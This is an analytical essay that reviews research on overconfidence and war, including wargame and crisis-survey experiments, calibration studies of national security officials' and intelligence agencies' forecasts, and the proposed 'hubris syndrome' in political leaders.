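*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Johnson, the political scientist Rose McDermott and colleagues, reports the experiment that writers on overconfidence and war cite most often. They recruited 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, and obtained complete data from 186. They paired the players as leaders of two countries in a dispute over diamonds. In each of six rounds, each player divided their country's wealth between its army, infrastructure and cash reserves, and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players received a fee and expected a bonus if they won, which they could do through several strategies.

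Before playing, they predicted where they would finish among the 200. The average prediction was 72nd, well above the middle. On average, men expected to come 56th or 57th and women expected to come 94th, which was not significantly different from the middle.

The players' average prediction of 72nd does not prove overconfidence by itself. Under Benoît and Dubra's limit, rational players could have predicted an average rank as high as about 50th, provided that each named the rank he thought he was as likely to beat as to miss. But rational players need some evidence for predicting a high rank, and if that evidence is any good, those who predict high ranks should tend to achieve them. In the wargame the correlation between predicted and actual rank was weak and negative, so overplacement is the more likely explanation.

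Johnson, McDermott and colleagues found that the 47 players who attacked without provocation had predicted higher ranks for themselves than the other players had. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The difference was not significant among men alone or among women alone.

That loss matters because men were both more confident and more likely to attack, which could make attackers more confident on average even if confidence and attacking were unrelated within each sex. In an invented example, 100 men all predict that they will come 56th and 40 of them attack, while 100 women all predict 94th and 10 attack. Within each sex, attackers and non-attackers are equally confident. Yet the average prediction is about 64th for the 50 attackers and 79th for the 150 others, because most of the attackers are men.

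Splitting a sample in half also makes a real link harder to detect, so the wargame does not rule one out. But it is weaker evidence of a link between overconfidence and attack than later descriptions imply. Six years later, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Dead Certain* that its results "clearly showed" that more overconfident players were more likely to attack, without mentioning the results within each sex.

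### Testosterone

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues measured testosterone in the wargame as a possible explanation for why men were more confident and aggressive. Within each sex, it predicted neither confidence nor attacks. A link that appears only when the sexes are combined could be explained equally well by any other difference between men and women, because men have far more testosterone than women.

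The sex difference in confidence may be specific to the wargame. Across seven studies that reported results for both sexes, Zell and colleagues found almost identical better-than-average effects, 0.63 for women and 0.61 for men. Men may expect to do better at war in particular, perhaps because they think of it as a male activity.

Giving people testosterone is a better test of its effects than measuring what they already have, because who has more is then random. The largest such trial, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), gave 1,000 men a nasal gel that contained either testosterone or a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which. The dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80 percent. Half an hour later the men played games for money that measured generosity, trust, their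 response to unfair offers, their appetite for risk and their willingness to compete.

Testosterone had no detectable effect on any of the nine outcomes that Dreber and colleagues chose in advance. Earlier trials that reported effects used between 24 and 118 people, few enough for chance to produce misleading results. Confidence was not among the nine outcomes. The closest was whether a man chose to be paid for beating others rather than for each task he completed, a choice that should appeal to someone who expects to win. Men on testosterone chose competition 1.9 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

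Given the trial's results, a brief rise in testosterone is unlikely to make a cautious man bold. The trial cannot rule out effects from years of high testosterone or from exposure before birth, and it did not simulate war.

### Confidence in three imagined crises

People in a wargame may attack because they want to win the game. *Dead Certain* addressed this problem by asking 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them students, what they would do as president of the United States. They read about a hijacked airliner, a resurgent Taliban in Afghanistan, and a Latin American leader who threatened American business interests. In each crisis they could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they were told that there was no right answer. They chose negotiation 56 percent of the time, force 34 percent and concessions 10 percent. They also rated how likely their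 chosen policy was to succeed, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Students who chose more forceful policies were more confident in them. The correlation was 0.19. On the measure used, this means that when two students differed in both confidence and forcefulness, the more confident one also chose the more forceful policy about six times in ten. The link was significant in the Afghan and Latin American crises but not in the hijacking. Scores on a general personality test for optimism did not predict how forceful students' policies were, so general optimism does not explain the link.

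Johnson and colleagues state that they measured confidence, not overconfidence. The crises were imaginary, so nobody can know which policies would have worked. The researchers suggest that the most confident students were more likely to be overconfident, which is reasonable, but a student who gave his policy a nine may have chosen an excellent one.

Party loyalty complicates this result, as sex complicates the wargame. Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats. Within each party, the correlation between confidence and aggression almost disappeared, falling to 0.04 among the 19 Republicans and 0.05 among the 55 Democrats. It was clearly positive only among the 33 independents, at 0.33. When Johnson and colleagues adjusted for political ideology and nine personality measures, confidence still predicted aggression. When they adjusted for party instead of ideology,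 in an analysis of only 67 people, the estimated effect hardly changed but was no longer significant by the usual standard.

The link also has a rational explanation. A sensible president would want better odds before ordering an attack than before opening talks, because a failed attack does more harm. Suppose everyone uses force only when it has at least a 70 percent chance of success, and negotiates when talks have at least a 40 percent chance. Those who choose force will then be more confident on average than those who negotiate, even if none of them is biased.

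Johnson and colleagues rejected this explanation, arguing that concessions can be just as damaging as fighting and that the explanation does not account for the parties' different levels of confidence. When Republicans and Democrats chose the same policy in the same crisis, the Republicans were more confident in all but one comparison, although none of the differences was significant. These arguments help to show that Republicans were more confident in general, but not that confidence made individual students choose force. Students rated a policy they had already chosen, and choosing it may have made some of them more confident.

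### Do most biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon made a broader claim in a magazine article, *Why Hawks Win*, and then in a 2009 book chapter, *Hawkish Biases*. They use "hawk" to mean someone inclined to use force and sceptical of concessions. According to *Dead Certain*, they concluded that all the biases Kahneman and his colleagues had uncovered in forty years push decisions in a hawkish direction, many of them by producing overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the chapter at length in a largely favourable blog post, *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*.

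Some of the biases they describe could lead to war without optimism about winning it. People overestimate how easily others can read their feelings and intentions. A government that means no harm may therefore assume its rival knows this and do too little to reassure it. The rival sees a threat and arms itself, and the first government takes this as hostility.

Another bias is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. The bias would hinder bargaining even between governments that agreed on who would win a war. Suppose A needs 0.40 of the province to prefer peace, and B offers 0.45. If A values the offer at only 0.35 because it comes from B, A will refuse it.

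Kahneman and Renshon relied on the 2006 wargame for their evidence about overconfidence, reporting that unprovoked attackers were especially likely to be overconfident. They concluded that fewer wars would occur if leaders judged their chances realistically, but their evidence for this conclusion is no stronger than the wargame.

Caplan thinks they did too little to guard against hindsight, since wars that went badly make hawks look biased, and that they should have asked whether each bias could also favour doves. He also faults them for not citing Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast poorly. He argues that poor forecasting, combined with a moderate moral objection to killing innocent people, amounts to a hawkish bias. Finally, he says they overlooked people's wish to say what sounds admirable, which gives hawks a further advantage because "Let's stand up for our country" sounds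 better than "Maybe we'll lose".

The request to test each bias in both directions is the most damaging, because research on self-assessment has already found biases that can favour doves. People rank themselves too low on hard tasks, and overprecision can make a pessimist too sure of defeat. A leader can also be overconfident that a treaty will hold or that a concession will satisfy an enemy. Whether the biases favour hawks or doves on balance depends on how strong each one is and how often it applies, so counting them cannot settle the question.

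### From students to heads of government

These findings should not be dismissed just because many of the participants were students. Zell and colleagues found no difference between the better-than-average effect in student samples and in 113 other samples (0.77 and 0.78). The effect does vary with age. Their estimates fall from 0.88 at age 20 to 0.66 at 45 and 0.44 at 70, so a head of government in his sixties should on average show a weaker effect than the students in *Dead Certain*. However, these figures come from different people at different ages, so they do not show that individuals become more modest as they grow older.

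In research from the 1970s that Johnson and colleagues describe, Lloyd Etheredge studied senior US State Department officials and asked about 49 foreign policy crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who were more domineering towards their subordinates and families were more likely to favour threatening or using force. This trait alone predicted an official's preference more than 75 percent of the time. Personality can therefore matter among professionals too, but Etheredge measured dominance, and a domineering official may still judge the odds of a war accurately.

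Neither the wargame nor *Dead Certain* randomly varied people's confidence, which is a more serious problem than the students' age. Both measured the confidence that people brought with them or reported after choosing, which is correlated with other traits, including sex and party. To show that overconfidence causes attacks, an experimenter could give randomly chosen players an inflated report of their skill in practice rounds and see whether they attacked more often than players who received an accurate one. This would show cause and effect within the game, but the size of the effect in a real crisis would remain uncertain.

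Heads of government also decide under very different conditions from students filling in a questionnaire. They have intelligence reports, time to think, and advisers who may correct their errors or share them. Holding power may also change how they judge. The enormous stakes should encourage care, but leaders, unlike the students, have political reasons to look confident.

Leaders are also unusual in that most have won a long series of elections or party struggles on the way to office. Like drivers who have never had an accident, they have good reason to think themselves better than average at the skills that got them there. But these victories are much weaker evidence of skill at judging a war, and a leader who treats them as proof of military judgement will be overconfident even if his opinion of himself as a politician is accurate.

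## Surveys and forecast records of national security officials

Heads of government do not take psychologists' tests, but researchers have measured the confidence of many of the officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts who advise them. Some researchers surveyed these officials and asked them to estimate probabilities. Others collected forecasts that officials had made at work and checked them against what happened. Officials were far too confident in the largest survey but not confident enough in the largest set of working forecasts.

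### A survey of 1,894 officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023, and reported the results in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College, which officers typically attend when they reach the rank of colonel. About a quarter were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and more than 90 percent of students took part in most classes, so the results do not depend much on who chose to answer.

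Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements concerned the present, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were predictions, such as that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 58 percent of the time. When officials were certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

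A calibration curve plots the share of statements that were true against the probability people assigned to them. Perfect calibration produces a straight diagonal line. Overconfidence makes the line flatter, because statements that people think almost certain are true less often than they expect, and statements they nearly rule out are true more often. Friedman's curve rises from 32 percent at a stated probability of 10 percent to 57 percent at a stated probability of 90 percent. The officials could therefore tell likely statements from unlikely ones to some extent, but when their stated probabilities differed by 80 points, the share of statements that were true differed by only 25 points.

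The Brier score puts a price on this. An official who gives a statement a 90 percent chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it is true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is false. If 57 percent of such statements are true, the average score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354.

An official who had said 57 percent each time would have had an average Brier score of 0.245, slightly better than the 0.250 for always answering 50 percent. On these statements, the officials' knowledge improved their average score by 0.005, and their excess certainty worsened it by 0.109.

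The mean Brier score across the survey was 0.280. About 68 percent of officials scored worse than 0.250, so they would have done better by answering "50 percent" every time. Friedman calculates that 96 percent would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

All 19 classes were overconfident, as were civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. Non-Americans were slightly less overconfident, perhaps only because they found a survey in English harder to engage with. Men and women were about equally overprecise, although men in the diamond wargame ranked themselves higher than women did.

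Officials' unfamiliarity with putting numbers on their beliefs does not explain the result either. In four rounds of the survey, Friedman had some randomly chosen officials answer with the verbal terms that US intelligence agencies use instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

### Comparison with the public

Friedman compares the officials with two groups from outside government. The first was 775 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The second was more than 2,000 volunteers who predicted world events in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project. The table gives the share of statements or predictions that proved true.

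| Stated chance | Officials | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The online workers took the same survey as one National War College class, and their results suggest that a career in national security does little to improve a person's calibration. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, a news article from Friedman's university, Dartmouth, reports that he has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

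The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were only moderately overconfident, and the best of them, whom the project called superforecasters, were highly accurate. These better results do not prove that amateurs judge world affairs better than officials do, because the volunteers answered different questions, could think for longer, and could revise their forecasts as news came in.

The choice of questions also affects the officials' figures, since almost anyone will look overconfident on a survey full of surprising facts and underconfident on one full of obvious facts. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found much the same pattern in nearly every subset he examined, so a few trick questions cannot explain it. But nobody knows whether his questions were harder or easier than those that come up in a war council, so a minister who hears a general say "90 percent" should not simply replace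 it with 58 percent.

### Two opposite statements

The officials erred more by believing false statements than by doubting true ones. They were 33 points too high when they put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, and 22 points too low when they put it at 10 percent. The survey's wording could have caused this difference, so Friedman ran an experiment. He asked some officials for the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements cannot both be true, so the average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

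Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever a questioner says. He thinks the same habit may contribute to mutual optimism.

This could make two governments too optimistic even if neither is vain. If A's advisers ask "Will we win?" and B's advisers ask the same about B, each group may give its own side a 55 percent chance in an even contest because the two groups are judging different statements. In the bargaining example, a gap of that size prevents a deal only if both sides expect war to do them little damage. Advisers who asked "Will we lose?" would be too pessimistic, so the effect depends on which question a government habitually asks. This is speculation from a survey about other subjects, but a government could easily test it by putting both questions to different advisers.

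### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials how earlier classes had done. They spent an average of two minutes looking at a calibration curve and reading that almost everybody would have scored better by being less certain. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the material. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

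Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to greater caution. The trained officials' answers were on average 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 points for the others. There is little sign that the trained officials became better at telling true statements from false ones, and their average score was still worse than 0.250.

The officials took the survey immediately after reading the material, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. Friedman proposes repeated surveys to find out. Results from the Good Judgment Project are somewhat encouraging, since forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of online training made better predictions than those who had none. According to Dartmouth, the military colleges have since added Friedman's training to their core courses.

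### Canadian intelligence forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made for the Canadian government. The forecasts came from the internal versions of reports written between 2005 and 2011, and each had a numerical probability. One, edited to remove sensitive details, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division then judged whether each event had happened.

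The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes break that score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The first number is the score the analysts would have earned by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. They improved on it by 0.182 because they could tell which events were more likely, and lost 0.016 because their stated probabilities did not quite match how often the events happened.

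Most of that small loss came from underconfidence. On average, the forecasts were about 8 points too close to 50 percent. When Mandel and Barnes treated a stated 75 percent as 90 and a stated 90 as certain, with matching changes below 50, the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

Friedman recommends the opposite correction. He advises officials to treat likely outcomes as closer to 60 percent than to 90, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. A minister who did that with the Canadian reports would have made good forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first examining their own forecasts. Few agencies could do so, because most do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

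Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined another 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, such as "likely", and converted the words into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated but underconfident.

### American forecasts about nuclear weapons

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Nicholas Miller checked 199 judgements that US intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966 about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent were correct, but the early ones were poor. The article's online appendix shows how many forecasts came true at each level of confidence.

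| Probability attached to the forecast | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the 1950s the agencies were as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, but by the 1960s they were well calibrated. Miller concludes that they had learned from their early failures, and tests several other explanations. New staff do not seem to explain the change, since eight of the thirteen members of the supervising board in 1957 were still there in both 1958 and 1960, while the share of correct judgements rose from 56 to 92 percent. The new Corona spy satellites do not explain it either, because they mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programmes. Accuracy rose most for the countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958.

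The early record is small, however, and its errors are probably related. Analysts who overestimate the general appeal of nuclear weapons will be wrong about many countries, so a few dozen bad forecasts may come from one or two bad assumptions.

Most of the early mistakes were predictions that a country would seek the bomb when it did not. The agencies made this mistake at least twice about each of seven countries: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Six of the seven were American allies, so the list is weak support for Johnson's argument that governments exaggerate threats from the outside world. It fits better with a general readiness to believe that something will happen, like the one in Friedman's experiment with opposite statements, than with suspicion of enemies.

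Friedman also cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts from US intelligence reports. It found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five other analysts read the forecasts and estimated the probability each one implied. Their estimates correlated with their own opinions (0.52), so the study's results partly reflect those opinions.

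### Why quick answers and finished reports differ

Officials answering a survey give their first impressions alone, in a few seconds or minutes, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well, consulted colleagues and then had to satisfy a manager. This process at least gave other people a chance to object, whether or not groups generally correct their members' biases.

Mandel and Barnes think the Canadian analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients. They contrast the analysts with the political experts Philip Tetlock studied, who knew their forecasts would be anonymous and were overconfident. Two findings support this explanation. The Canadians were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, and they were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, although people are usually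 overconfident on hard questions.

The difference may also arise because survey respondents had to give a probability for every statement, including those they knew nothing about, while analysts can leave out a forecast they are unsure of or word it too vaguely to be checked. Mandel and Barnes could not use about 16 percent of the forecasts because the wording was too imprecise to convert into a probability. When they counted all of these as 50 percent guesses, the mean Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.097, so vague wording explains little of the analysts' success. Nobody can run this check on forecasts that analysts never wrote down.

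Some of the forecasts may have been easy, since it is usually safe to predict that two countries at peace will not go to war in the next six months. A predicted "event" could also be something not happening, such as two distrustful partners failing to form an alliance, so a high rate of predicted events would not show that the analysts had foreseen much change. But in their later study, Mandel and Barnes looked for evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' skill and found none.

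Review cannot be the whole explanation, because a senior board reviewed the American nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 and they were still badly overconfident. Friedman suggests that an organisation, depending on how it works, may curb its members' intuitive overconfidence or even overcorrect it. A researcher could test this by having the same officials answer the same questions twice, first on their own and then through their agency's normal process.

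Good reports also help only if leaders use them. Friedman argues that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country after Saddam Hussein fell. When leaders decide this way, the survey may be a better guide to their errors than the Canadian reports.

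### From world affairs to one's own army

Friedman's survey measures overprecision, whereas Johnson's thesis is about overestimation and overplacement of one's own side. Overprecise officials can be too sure of defeat as well as of victory, so the survey results are not a reason to expect them to lean towards war. A more direct test of Johnson's claim would sort the survey questions by whether a wrong answer flattered the official's own country.

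Overprecision can still make a bad plan look safe. Suppose an invasion will succeed only if the enemy's army collapses, its capital surrenders and its people do not resist, and advisers call each of these 90 percent likely. If the three are independent, the plan has a 73 percent chance of success. If such judgements are right only 57 percent of the time, as in the survey, the chance is 19 percent. Overprecision would also mislead a government about a peace plan that depended on three hopeful assumptions.

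These studies also cover mid-career officials and analysts rather than the leaders who decide on war. Leaders may be more confident than these officials, or may have learned caution as they rose to power. None of the survey's respondents came from Russia or China. Friedman found similar results at all four colleges, so one country's habits are unlikely to explain them, but he accepts that the results may not hold for states that do not send officials to NATO's institutions.

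## Medical and biographical studies of hubris in leaders

Most psychological studies of presidents and prime ministers rely on biographies, medical records and the memories of people who knew them. David Owen, a neurologist who was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, used such material to argue that high office itself changes some leaders. If he is right, a leader who judged decisions about war soundly on taking office might judge them badly a few years later.

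### The proposed syndrome

In *Hubris Syndrome: An Acquired Personality Disorder?* (*Brain*, 2009), Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described hubris syndrome as a personality change that develops after someone gains great power and usually fades when the power is gone. In an earlier article, *Hubris syndrome* (2008), Owen wrote that the risk grows with how much power a leader has and how long they hold it. He thought that modesty, openness to criticism and a sense of humour gave some protection.

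The psychiatrist Gerald Russell lists the fourteen signs in *Psychiatry and politicians* (2011), a review of Owen's work. They fall roughly into five groups. An asterisk marks the signs that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome.

| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Image | Sees the world as a place to win glory through power; acts mainly to look good; cares too much about presentation |
| Identity and speech | Speaks with messianic zeal; treats himself and the nation as one*; uses the royal "we"* |
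| Self and others | Has excessive self-confidence; shows open contempt for others |
| Accountability | Answers only to history or God; is certain that they will vindicate him* |
| Judgement and conduct | Loses contact with reality; is restless and impulsive*; lets moral conviction override practicality, cost and outcome*; neglects the details of policy and so governs incompetently |

Seven of the fourteen signs are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, a lasting pattern of grandiosity, hunger for admiration and lack of empathy. Two more overlap with antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. To have hubris syndrome, a person in power must show at least three of the signs, including at least one of the five unique to the syndrome. Owen excludes people who already have a mental illness or brain damage.

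This rule is so loose that four leaders could qualify without sharing a single sign. A leader who acts to look good, worries about presentation and says "we" too often would also qualify, even if he judged every risk correctly. Several signs, such as excessive self-confidence and loss of contact with reality, suggest overconfidence, but the diagnosis does not require any of them.

### Five leaders and one war

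Owen and Davidson considered the US presidents and British prime ministers in office since 1908 and classed five as having hubris syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. Owen had named all of them except Chamberlain in an article the previous year.

Chamberlain is best known for trying to avoid war at Munich in 1938. If he had hubris syndrome, then the condition does not always push a leader towards war.

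The other cases provide little evidence about how wars start. Lloyd George became prime minister in the middle of the First World War, and Russell places his turn to arrogance in 1921 and 1922, after the war had ended. The war scholar Lawrence Freedman writes in *Mental states and political decisions* (2011) that Thatcher's hubristic tendencies were clearest at the end of her premiership, in her dealings with Germany and the European Union. The Falklands War came much earlier, in her third year, and Argentina started it by invading the islands. On these accounts, the five diagnoses include only one decision to start a war, the joint decision by Bush and Blair to invade Iraq.

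Bush and Chamberlain also fit poorly with a theory about long tenure. Bush had been president for just over two years when he invaded Iraq, and Chamberlain had been prime minister for sixteen months when he went to Munich. Owen and Davidson require a leader to have held power for some time before the signs appear, but they set no minimum.

Russell did not discuss Bush and Blair because he thought their decisions too recent to judge. He used Lloyd George and Richard Nixon instead, citing Owen's 2008 book for strong evidence of hubris syndrome in Nixon. Yet Nixon is not one of the five leaders Owen and Davidson judged to have the syndrome. Russell also mentions Nixon's depression and heavy drinking, and says that doctors should not diagnose the syndrome in anyone with a history of major depression. Even people who accept the idea of the syndrome can therefore find it hard to say who has it.

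### Judging leaders after the event

Owen and Davidson judged each leader knowing how that leader's career had turned out. This matters because, as Freedman explains, whether self-confidence is "excessive", or an action reckless rather than bold, is partly a matter of opinion, and people tend to form that opinion once they know the result. He considers Thatcher's decision to fight for the Falklands an enormous gamble. It succeeded, but he thinks people would still be debating her recklessness if it had failed.

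Russell proposed that doctors replace the fourteen signs with a broader judgement of whether a leader in power was behaving dysfunctionally and making unwise, risky decisions that harmed the people he represented. He wanted this judgement to be independent of politics, but it would depend even more than the signs did on how the decisions turned out. A fairer test would give raters documents written before each decision, with the names removed, and include risky decisions that succeeded.

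Biographers can also find a medical cause where a simpler explanation would do. Russell, following Owen, attributes John F. Kennedy's failure at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 largely to illness and badly coordinated drugs, and his success in the Cuban missile crisis a year later to better treatment. Freedman thinks Kennedy learned from the Bay of Pigs to question his advisers more closely. Both explanations fit the two events, so we can't tell from the events alone which is right.

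The study also lacked a comparison group, such as ministers who never reached the top or leaders whose policies succeeded, so nobody knows how many ordinary politicians would meet the criteria. If politicians without the syndrome each had a 10 percent chance of showing each sign, independently of the others, about 13 percent of them would meet the criteria. If the chance were 20 percent, about 47 percent would. The 10 and 20 percent chances are invented, but they show how much the meaning of a diagnosis depends on how common the signs are among politicians generally.

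### Is it a valid diagnosis?

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence for deciding whether a diagnosis describes a real condition. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, applied them to hubris syndrome.

- **Clinical description.** Selten praises Owen and Davidson's account but finds some of their signs too complicated. He proposes a simpler definition: a marked personality change after gaining power or overwhelming success, with grandiosity and at least one of irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or lack of planning.
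- **Laboratory study.** He cites research on leaders' speech, which he finds promising.
- **Exclusion of other disorders.** Selten calls this the most important challenge. Narcissistic personality disorder is particularly hard to rule out, because a doctor would need to know what the leader was like before gaining power.
- **Follow-up.** He knows of no systematic study of how the syndrome develops over time. Anecdotes suggest that leaders often continue to lack self-criticism, which sits uneasily with Owen's claim that the symptoms usually fade after they lose power.
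- **Family study.** Selten thinks this would be of little use, because great power rarely comes to more than one member of a family.

Selten also points out that a syndrome has no scientific standing if experts cannot agree on who has it. Psychiatrists usually test agreement by having several colleagues observe the same interview, but a leader with hubris syndrome is unlikely to cooperate. Selten suggests following successful young politicians and business people over time, or having experts monitor heads of government in office for more than eight or ten years.

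He concludes that the syndrome deserves further study and consideration for official recognition. His own review supports further study much more strongly than it supports recognition. Owen and Davidson have described a recognisable pattern of behaviour, but nobody has shown that independent raters can identify it reliably or that it is distinct from narcissism. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, includes the syndrome.

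Some critics doubt that medicine should be involved at all. Wessely (2006), in *The psychiatry of hubris*, noted that psychiatrists have largely stopped using insulting labels for difficult or dangerous people. Russell reports that another critic, MacSuibhne, argued that leaders who grow out of control are a political problem and that calling this a disease is a mistake. *The hubris syndrome* (2011), a letter responding to Russell and Owen, suggests that hubris may be a normal human response to power. It proposes studying the syndrome in tyrants, because elections and other checks limit how far democratic leaders can indulge it. Owen and Davidson's sample of presidents and prime ministers left out the leaders whose power was least restrained.

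### Owen's replies

Owen has accepted some of this criticism. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), a talk to psychiatrists in New York, he joked that it must be hubristic to define a new syndrome forty years after he stopped practising medicine. He repeated that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the syndrome related to narcissistic personality disorder. In an afterword to *Psychiatry and politicians* (2011), Owen welcomed Russell's simpler criteria and admitted that he had too little psychiatric knowledge and experience.

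He cares less about the label than his critics do. Russell quotes him as writing that it "does not really matter" whether hubris syndrome becomes a separate diagnosis or a type of narcissistic personality disorder. In The Conversation's interview *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, he compared hubris syndrome with post-traumatic stress disorder, which he said had taken twenty years to gain acceptance.

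In studying the causes of war, whether leaders really change matters more than what the condition is called. But if the condition is only narcissism that leaders already had, Owen's main claim, that power causes the change, is wrong.

Owen has also looked for a biological cause. His afterword describes an experiment on 35 patients with Parkinson's disease. Some received a placebo after being told they had a 75 percent chance of getting the real drug, and their brains released more dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward. This did not happen when the stated chance was 25 or 50 percent. Owen suggested the expectations that come with power might have a similar effect.

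A chapter in a book he co-edited, *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), proposes almost the opposite, that the long-term stress of leadership depletes dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which impairs the parts of the brain that control decisions. Both ideas are still speculative when applied to leaders, and they conflict on whether power raises or lowers dopamine.

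### Measuring hubris in speech

Researchers can study leaders who will not see a psychiatrist by analysing what they say in public. In a 2014 paper in *Cortex*, the neurologist Peter Garrard and colleagues, including Owen, compared the answers that Thatcher, Blair and John Major gave to questions in parliament. According to the Maudsley Philosophy Group's *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, they chose Thatcher and Blair because the two were said to meet the criteria and Major because he did not.

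Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" throughout their premierships than Major did at any point in his. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) reported that other changes in their wording seemed to follow the development of their hubristic behaviour, and that Blair's speech changed before the invasion of Iraq.

The finding about "we" is weak evidence of a change caused by power, because the difference was there throughout. A lasting difference in style, or in how each leader saw the party and government, would produce the same result. Thatcher and Blair also had large majorities for most of their time in office, while Major led a divided party with a small one. Blair's use of "I", "me" and "sure" grew over time. The increase in "sure" might indicate growing confidence, but a leader adopting the royal "we" would be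 expected to use "I" less often.

Because the royal "we" is one of the fourteen signs, finding more of it in leaders already classed as hubristic does not independently confirm the diagnosis. With only three leaders, any other difference between Major and the other two could also explain the results.

Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, provide a better test of change because two of the four prime ministers they studied served more than one term. They analysed 454 short replies and remarks made in the Hungarian parliament between 1998 and 2018, choosing types of speech unlikely to have been written in advance. Hungarian verb endings show whether the subject is "I" or "we", so the researchers counted verbs as well as pronouns.

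| Prime minister and term | Share of first-person pronouns that were "we" | Share of first-person verbs that were "we" |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–14 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–18 | 54% | 40% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–06 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–09 | 54% | 45% |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–04 | 31% | 32% |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–10 | 38% | 36% |

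Both Orbán and Gyurcsány used "we" more in their second terms. Magyari and colleagues attribute this to growing hubris and suggest that long periods in office may encourage it. However, Orbán had spent the eight years between his first two terms out of office, when hubris syndrome should have faded, and his use of "we" did not rise further in his third term. Gyurcsány's first-term figure is based on only 26 pronouns, though the larger sample of verbs shows a similar change.

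The researchers had no separate measure of hubris to check their interpretation against. A prime minister in a second term has a record to defend, which is a more ordinary reason to say "we". Even if the word does indicate hubris, the researchers did not compare its use with the accuracy of leaders' forecasts or the risks those leaders took.

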